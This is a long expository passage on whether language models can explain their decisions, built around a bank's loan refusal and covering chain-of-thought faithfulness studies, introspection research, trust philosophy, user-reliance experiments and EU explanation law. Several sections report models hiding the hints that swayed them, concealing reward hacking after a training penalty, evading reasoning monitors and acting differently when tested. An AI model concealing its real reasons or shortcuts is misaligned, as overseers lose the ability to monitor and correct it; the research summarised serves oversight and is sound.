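A model's chain of thought becomes input for its answer, so unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can help cause that answer. Lanham and co-authors tested how much Claude models' answers depend on this reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into a crucial step, it was probably not relying on that step. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the results varied a good deal from task to task.

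Researchers at Anthropic can sometimes use their tracing method to check whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation it performed. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its written reasoning described. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

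Another user asked for five times this cosine, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. Its written steps go from 0.8 to 4, so they look like an independent check of the user's answer. A loan officer who types "this one looks like a refusal to me" before asking for an assessment might likewise get one that looks independent but was worked backwards from that remark.

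### Hints that change the answer

Tracing one answer takes hours, so most researchers use a quicker test. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Since the hint very probably caused the switch, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In one version of this test, Turpin and co-authors (2023) showed models examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and gave reasons unrelated to the pattern.

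In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The hints written into the prompts always pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the hint made the model switch to that answer. In 69.7 percent of these cases, the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint, as judged by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had almost no relation to their size.

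These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they are weak evidence that models have become more open. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. He attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

Young scored the same cases with a second procedure. It first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the unclear cases. The table compares the two sets of results.

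| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

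The professor's row has the widest gap. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but they often seem not to have admitted that his opinion decided their answer. Someone who reads "the professor favours C, but let me work it out" followed by an argument for C will probably think that the argument produced the answer. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

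Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model matters as well. A remark in the furniture maker's file that a colleague refused her last year looks ordinary, whereas a stolen answer key looks improper, so a model swayed by the remark might well leave it out of its explanation.

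The applicant would also be unlikely to see the chain of thought. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords, and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have learned to keep answers short, which would produce the same figures. In either case, a bank that keeps only the letter loses the text more likely to mention what influenced the decision.

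### When a model has to write its steps down

Copying a hinted answer takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Longer calculations are harder to hide, because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and use it as input. Suppose the bank's model has to work out a firm's monthly surplus, use it to project a year of repayments, and apply a rule that depends on the result. If these steps are too many for one pass, some intermediate results have to appear in the text.

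Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2025 whether language models could evade monitors, the programs or people that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The models struggled to do so on tasks they could not solve without a chain of thought. OpenAI researchers argued the same year that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful. If a model writes out its plan to cheat, a monitor doesn't need a complete account of how the model chose to cheat.

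This gives less protection when a model can reason more without writing, as newer models can. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models with meaningless filler text where written reasoning would normally go. The filler contains no reasoning steps, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. On one task, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8 to 57.0 percent and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7 to 91.7 percent. The larger gain may partly reflect which responses the researchers could use, because Anthropic's software did not let them write the start of Opus 4.6's answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the problems even without filler.

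The tasks included multiplication and were narrower than assessing a loan, so a bank can't tell from these results how much of an assessment a model would leave unwritten. But the results are consistent with Lindsey's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 needs written reasoning much less than earlier models did. A recent model may write a short chain of thought because the problem was easy for it, and the text may then contain little of its reasoning.

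Some models can also control what they write in their chain of thought. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning on request, but it is not evidence that the model does so unasked. The score does weaken the assumption that a model could not conceal something if instructed to.

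### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

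According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the problem had become worse. The run was small, and Google didn't use it in any model it released. But the penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as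 at the beginning.

OpenAI had reported something similar in 2025, when penalising a model for stating its plans to cheat taught it to cheat without stating them. Google cites its own accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties does not guarantee that models will disclose what they do, though. In Anthropic's 2025 study, training that rewarded only the final answer taught models to exploit planted hints, and they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

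Suppose a bank's model sometimes writes in its chain of thought, "the owner is close to retirement, so this is risky". If the provider trains the model until such sentences disappear, the model may no longer consider the owner's age, or it may still consider it but write about cash flow instead. The chains of thought would look the same either way. The bank could find out which had happened by changing the age in the loan application and counting how often the model refuses it.

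### Detecting a planted concept

The evidence so far suggests that models often fail to report what influenced them. Some experiments test whether they can report on their own internal states at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey's October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, presents evidence that they can, at least sometimes.

Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. In the successful cases, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything related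 to the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own text. The report must have depended on the activations.

He also started the model's reply with a word that made no sense in context and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the activations at an earlier point in the text, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. The model was apparently consulting its earlier activations, which Sarkar's third step rules out, but tampering with those activations could make it give a false account of what it had done.

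These results disprove the claim that introspection is impossible, but they give little support to a model's ordinary explanations of itself. The model missed the concept about four times in five, even though the researcher had planted it and asked about it directly. Naming a concept that is present is also much easier than explaining which of several concepts caused a refusal.

Training may help a model explain itself. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans according to random weights on each option's attributes. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, they gave answers that matched the weights fairly well. Further training on accurate reports improved their answers, including about choices that this training had not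 covered.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li et al., 2025) used mechanistic interpretability to produce correct answers to questions about a model's internal features and about which parts of an input affected its output, then trained models to give those answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could learn to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests it was using information that only it had. Natural language autoencoders also put activations into words, but they use separately trained copies of the model, so their texts are not self-explanations.

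A model trained to explain itself is only as accurate as the answers it learned from. Plunkett and colleagues knew the true weights because they had chosen them, but nobody knows how much weight a bank's model gives to cash flow and trading history. A bank could check the model's reports by changing one figure at a time, but it would have to repeat this whenever the provider updated the model.

Sarkar proposes that chatbots respond to requests for explanations with the disclaimer "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", followed by arguments for and against the answer, labelled as arguments. Some models can explain a little of their own behaviour, so "I cannot reliably explain" would be more accurate. The rest of the proposal doesn't depend on whether the model can explain itself, because a list of arguments for and against the loan could help the loan officer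 think about the application even if none of them influenced the draft.

### People who invent reasons

Human loan officers can't reliably report their own reasoning either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all of them said no.

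This is the same design as in the planted-hint experiments, and people did no better than the models. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who were only told about the situation tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour from common theories about why anyone would act that way, not from observing the actual cause. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well.

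John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that critics apply a double standard by demanding more explanation from algorithms than from people. People accept a judge's or an official's reasons, stated in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking how the brain produced the decision. In Zerilli and co-authors' view, algorithms should have to give the same general kind of explanation, and demanding much more is hard to justify. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations, such as some in automated transport, do call for a higher standard for algorithms.

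There are at least two good reasons to ask more of the bank's model than of a loan officer. A bank may use one model for every application, so a hidden influence on it affects every applicant, not just those one prejudiced officer handles. The model is also much easier to check. Staff can run the same application forty times with one figure changed, but they can't make an officer forget a file and judge it afresh. Both reasons support more testing of the explanations a model gives, but neither requires the bank to describe every step in the network. More testing is compatible with most of what Zerilli and co-authors want.

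Uwe Peters makes a different objection in a 2023 paper, *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons*. He argues that when people give reasons, they often then regulate their behaviour to fit what they said. Suppose a loan officer tells the furniture maker that he refused her loan because her annual sales were below 200,000. He may have invented this reason on the spot. But when a firm with sales of 150,000 applies the next week, he has to refuse it too, explain the difference or look inconsistent, and his colleagues can remind him of what he said. So even if the reason was false of his first decision, it can become true of later ones. Peters holds that AI explanation systems don't regulate themselves in this way, and that their explanations may mislead people who reasonably expect them to.

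Language models are a partial exception within a single conversation, because whatever a model has written becomes part of its input. When Young told models that they had chosen a certain wrong answer before, they switched to it in about 11 percent of runs, which gives a rough idea of how strong this effect is. The models had not actually given that answer and were told no reasons for it, so the result shows at most a tendency towards consistency. A user can also exploit this tendency by making false claims about what the model said earlier.

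Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless someone arranges it. Writing the furniture maker's letter does not change the model's parameters, and the model will process the next firm's application as though the letter did not exist. Developers can train a model to behave more consistently with its stated reasons, but that changes its general behavior and does not commit it to anything in one applicant's letter.

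The bank could make the missing commitment by storing the reasons given in each letter, checking new decisions against them and having a person explain any conflict. The model's reasons would then affect later decisions much as the loan officer's do, though the bank would be responsible for keeping the commitment. Without such a system, nobody has made that commitment, even if the letter cites a short trading history and the furniture maker relies on it by waiting a year before applying again.

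## Trust in a system that no one can explain

The loan officer has to sign the draft refusal or overrule it without a dependable explanation, from the model or its engineers, of how it was produced. He may wonder whether he can trust the model. Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, and the two need different kinds of support.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), holds that trusting someone means relying on their good will. People can also rely on each other's habits, fear or self-interest without trusting each other. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. Baier also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who keep shopping there may no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they can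 still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

Trusting someone usually also means giving them some discretion. Even a simple errand can require judgement, since a child sent to post a letter may find the mailbox sealed. But discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Baier's later lecture *Trust* adds that trusting someone includes believing they are competent.

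On this account, a person can trust a language model only if the model can have good will towards someone. Developers train models to be helpful, and the resulting text is often considerate, but nobody has settled whether it reflects good will. The loan officer can leave the question open, because his evidence for the model's good will would be its behaviour over many cases, and that evidence would justify relying on the model even if it had none.

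Relying on a model offers less than trusting a well-meaning colleague. A colleague who meets an unexpected problem will usually try to do what the task was for, but a model's past dependability is a guide only while conditions stay much the same. Relying on a model is therefore hardest to justify in unusual cases.

Trust is an appropriate attitude toward the people around the model. The officer may trust the colleagues who tested it, and the furniture maker may trust the bank to treat her fairly. If managers knew that the drafts often got accounts wrong and sent them anyway, they would have betrayed her.

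AI researchers tend to use "trust" more loosely. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, which is closer to what Baier calls reliance. In this sense, a person's trust in a model is *warranted* if they have good reason to think it reliable in the kind of case at hand. Their reliance is *calibrated* if they rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

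Someone can have warranted trust without calibrated reliance. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 drafts are sound, and an officer who knows this signs them all. He has good reason to rely on each draft, but he also signs all 50 bad ones. A colleague who can partly tell sound drafts from bad ones rejects 40 of the bad drafts and 30 of the sound ones. She makes 40 mistakes instead of 50, signing 10 bad drafts and rejecting 30 sound ones.

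### The argument from trust to explanation

The case against trusting an unexplained model depends on two claims. The first is that nobody should trust a system in a particular case without good reason to think it reliable in that case. The second is that only an account of how the system reaches its outputs can provide such a reason. If both are true and nobody can explain the bank's model, the loan officer should not trust its drafts.

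Many writers on explainable AI assume, roughly, that people need explanations of a system in order to trust it. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) calls explainability "a structural necessity" for aligning language models with human values and institutional accountability. In medicine, the demand for explanations goes back to expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) quotes William Swartout, a researcher from that period, who wanted such systems to show that their advice was reasonable by the principles of the field.

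The reliability claim is hard to deny. The explanation claim is appealing because some systems get the right answers for the wrong reasons, such as the network that sorted photographs of tanks by the weather. An explanation would have revealed the problem, but so would testing the network on a few photographs of friendly tanks on cloudy days, which suggests that the tests were too narrow.

### Computational reliabilism

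Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain is justified in believing that it is raining, even if she doesn't know how eyes work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations whose steps no person can follow in full. Under their *computational reliabilism*, people should trust a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources, which the table illustrates with a weather simulation and the bank's model.

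| Source of evidence | Weather simulation | Bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and its forecasts match the weather | The drafts match what experienced staff find in the accounts |
| Robustness analysis | Slightly different assumptions give similar forecasts | Rewording an application leaves the decision unchanged |
| History of successes and failures | Years of forecasts compared with what happened | Past drafts, with errors counted for each type of firm |
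| Expert knowledge | Meteorologists judge whether the results make sense | Experienced lenders design the tests and review the results |

Staff could collect all of this evidence about the bank's model without tracing any refusal through the network. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general and calls it *externalist* because the justification does not depend on seeing how the algorithm works inside.

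If reliability alone justifies a belief, as some externalists hold, the loan officer could be justified in believing a draft even though he has no idea whether the system is reliable. That may be acceptable in a theory of knowledge, but he has to decide what to sign, and he can't base that decision on a fact he doesn't know. He needs to see evidence that the system is reliable, or to get it from someone he has reason to trust.

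It is also hard to say which process has to be reliable. Suppose the model makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 drafts, 15 of them among the 50 drafts about seasonal businesses. It is right 97 percent of the time overall but only 70 percent of the time for these businesses. If the furniture maker sells mostly garden benches, the lower figure is the better guide to her application. But if the bank has never recorded which firms are seasonal, its staff will quote the higher figure in good faith.

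### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

London answers the demand for explanations by pointing out that doctors have long used effective treatments before anyone knew how they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not publish the main part of its mechanism until 1971. In the meantime, doctors had good reason to prescribe it because they could see that it relieved their patients' headaches.

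Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial then found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo. The trial's results were better evidence about whether to use those drugs than a partly understood mechanism was.

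These cases refute the explanation claim as a general rule, because a test can give good reason to rely on something nobody can explain. But they don't show that an accurate model is enough. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, and the bank's equivalent would be to measure the decisions officers make with the model's help. A slightly less accurate model could lead to better decisions if officers found its mistakes easier to spot.

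Blackman's review of the debate in medicine finds a compelling case against unexplained AI systems that act on their own, but not against every medical use of unexplained AI. By that distinction, the bank's model is permissible because it only drafts letters. But if the loan officer signs whatever it drafts, the model is making the decisions, even if the bank formally assigns them to the officer.

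### Whether the reply works for language models

An aspirin trial tests a fixed substance at a known dose for a particular complaint. Language models differ from aspirin in several ways, and each makes a good test record a weaker guide to the next case.

If a bank's staff check 300 randomly chosen drafts that a language model wrote from applications and find no misread figures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the model misreads figures in fewer than 1 percent of such drafts. This result covers only applications like the ones they sampled. Language models accept any text, however, and the result is little help when an applicant attaches a lease in Polish or the bank starts using the same model to answer complaints.

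Providers also change their models, sometimes several times a year. The 300 drafts are evidence about the version that wrote them, and an update that improves the model overall may still introduce new mistakes. A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep one version for as long as it likes. Otherwise it needs to test every update on a set of old applications before relying on it, and add new kinds of application to the set as its business changes.

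A model's decision can also depend on how an application is worded. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite several studies in which models changed their answers when someone challenged them, rephrased the question or asked it again. Computational reliabilism treats robustness as evidence of reliability, so under that theory this instability counts against the model. The bank can at least measure it by having staff rewrite a hundred applications in different styles, without changing the facts, and count how many decisions change. Staff could then send any application with an unstable result to a person.

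Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and researchers have measured internal signs of such detection. The bank can get around this problem by checking a random sample of the model's drafts for genuine applications before they go out, because then there is no test to detect.

With or without a language model, the bank learns that it made a mistake when it lends to a firm that fails to repay, but it never finds out whether a firm it refused would have repaid. Staff can still compare the figures in a refusal with the accounts, but the bank has no record of refusals that were wrong about the risk. It could get one by lending to a small random selection of the firms that the model would refuse, though it would probably lose money on some of them.

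The reliabilist reply is therefore weaker for the bank's model than for aspirin. It still refutes the claim that only an explanation can justify trust, because the bank can test the model, monitor it and restrict its use. But explanations are more valuable when there is less evidence of reliability. If engineers showed that a refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, the bank would have good reason to distrust the decision without knowing whether she would have repaid. That explanation would have to be accurate, however, and models often explain themselves inaccurately.

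### More trust or better-placed trust

An explanation that leaves out the model's inner workings might still be useful if it helps readers notice mistakes. To test this, researchers give people answers from a system that is sometimes wrong and vary whether and how the answers are explained. An explanation that only raises trust will lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong, while one that improves calibration will lead them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

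Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using real systems. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. The explanations gave supporting facts but did not describe how the model worked.

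The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show how many of people's answers would be correct, given these rates, if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or nine times in ten.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers, Theta right half the time | Correct answers, Theta right nine times in ten |
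|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what a bank would want from an aid to its loan officers. When answers came with neither explanations nor sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

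Which aid works best depends on how accurate the system is. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources alone would produce more correct answers than explanations alone whenever Theta was right less than about 75 percent of the time. Above that, explanations would do better, simply because they make people agree with Theta more often. Someone who copied every answer from a system that was right 90 percent of the time would score 90 percent, well above any figure in the last column, because these participants would lose more by doubting right answers than they would gain by catching wrong ones. A loan officer who knows no more than they did might also make decisions less accurate by overruling a good system.

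In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with long explanations (a median of 115 words for one of the models), some with short ones (34 words) and some with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

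Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. The data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a participant was more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50 percent. People who read long explanations scored 54 percent, and those who saw only the statement of certainty scored 57 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

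Steyvers and colleagues also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. By the same measure, these figures identified the right answer in about 75 to 78 percent of pairs, compared with about 59 or 60 percent for people who read ordinary explanations. The models therefore contained information about their likely mistakes that was missing from their explanations. The gap may be smaller in newer models, but the effect of explanation length comes from readers, so a better model would not necessarily remove it.

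### Good explanations of wrong answers

A wrong answer can do more harm when it comes with an explanation. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of them also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. In some cases, the researchers had asked GPT-3 to argue for the wrong verdict. "Deceptive" refers to these explanations and does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

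When the system labelled a false headline true, people's belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the system gave an explanation. When it labelled a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with an explanation. The researchers had selected the most suitable explanations and checked their logic, so these effects probably show what well-made false explanations can do, and a typical mistake might be less convincing.

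They also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not originally planned this comparison, and the difference may simply reflect how much room the ratings had to change, rather than any special power of falsehood. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true cannot raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it, but has room to lower it much further when a false explanation disputes it.

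The loan officer's experience may not protect him. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when a deceptive explanation supported them. Participants rated their own knowledge, so real expertise might still help. Scores on a short test of careful thinking made no clear difference. People believed false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, when the explanation did not logically support its verdict.

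### Sources, stated doubts and contradictions

Visible contradictions seem to help readers for the same reason. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these had arisen by accident, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

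Training a model to write more consistent explanations is risky if its answers don't also become more accurate, because readers lose one of their few warnings of a mistake. A bank could instead use software to highlight contradictions in a draft.

Sources help only if they are good and people look at them. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent when they ignored the links. People chose whether to look, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which is not always true of the sources language models give.

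In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with a verdict from a small language model and, on the same screen, two documents that opened with a click. A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. A loan officer faces a similar choice when he can either sign a draft or go back to the file.

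People used the verdict 73.4 percent of the time when it was right and 35.7 percent when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to either figure, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations reduced this share from 83 percent among participants who saw none to 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups.

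This is much better calibration than Kim and colleagues found, plausibly because participants had the evidence close at hand. The experiment cannot prove this, because every group had the documents. The claims also differed, and "do more research" is an easier way to reject an answer than committing to the opposite one. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Sun (2026) warns that explanations that misrepresent a model's process can give users unjustified confidence.

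A statement of uncertainty can also mislead. Warren and colleagues displayed high certainty for half of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones, so the displayed certainty did not indicate which verdicts were right. Participants still used 62.6 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty. Some also treated statistics in the documents as a sign of a respectable source, although the researchers had removed every source's name.

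Statements of uncertainty are more useful when they match the model's real chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording, such as "I am not sure", happened to match the model's own confidence. People's confidence then tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but their answers did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so even when warned that the model might be wrong, they had no better answer to choose.

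### The officer's desk

A loan officer is in a stronger position than these participants because he has the accounts and can look up a sales figure that the draft marks as uncertain. The experiments suggest that the bank should put the relevant page of the accounts next to each figure in the draft, keep the written reasons short and highlight contradictions. It should show a certainty score only after checking that drafts marked 90 percent certain are sound about 90 percent of the time. In the furniture maker's case, the misread sales figure would have appeared next to the correct one.

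These are reasonable inferences, but the experiments asked members of the public to judge trivia, headlines and factual claims. A credit decision is partly a forecast of whether a firm will repay, which the officer can't look up in the file. Evidence on the screen would help him catch a misread figure much more than it would help him judge whether weak cash flow justifies a refusal.

For judgements of that kind, the bank could ask him to write down his own view before he sees the draft. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on healthy food choices that restricted access to an AI's recommendations so that people had to think for themselves. This made them rely on the AI less when it was wrong, but they also found it more demanding, so busy staff might avoid it.

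The bank can also test whether its officers rely on the model only when they should. Suppose it puts deliberate mistakes into 20 of 100 practice drafts, and an officer signs 76 of the 80 sound drafts (95 percent) and 6 of the 20 faulty ones (30 percent). If he signs 60 percent of the faulty drafts when the model's reasons appear beside them, the bank should remove the reasons, even if he says he likes them.

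All of this takes time. In the experiment with Theta, people who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't. An officer who handles sixty files a day needs another hour if he spends one extra minute on each. If the bank has set his workload assuming that he will just read the draft and sign it, he will probably do that, whatever else is on the screen.

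## The legal right to an explanation

The loan officer can check a draft against the accounts, but the furniture maker has only the letter. If she thinks the refusal is wrong, she has to find out from the bank how it made the decision. European law gives some applicants a right to an explanation. The main provisions are in the EU's law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in the new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act.

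Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), scholars argued for six years about whether this wording created a right to an explanation. In 2017 Goodman and Flaxman said it did, while Wachter and co-authors disagreed. A dispute about a phone contract eventually settled the question.

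### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her.

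In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding an explanation. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had combined some social and demographic data about her "in an equivalent manner", which didn't help her understand the score.

CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined to do so, saying the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have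 to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule for other people in the six months before and after hers.

She had good reason to want to check. The score the company had sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to tell her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK won in the federal court.

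### What the company had to explain

The judges first considered the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between language versions of the GDPR. The French and Dutch versions require useful information, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress the importance of the information. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it is of a certain quality. The judges combined these meanings. They also reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. They concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

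The CJEU's English press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A company must explain the process even if it is complex. The judges suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

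To meet this standard, an explanation must be true and usable. A bank could not rely on a language model's untested account of its own reasons, because nobody would know whether those reasons were "actually applied". A log of the model's activations would also fail, because the applicant couldn't understand it. The letter about the misread sales figure does well on both counts.

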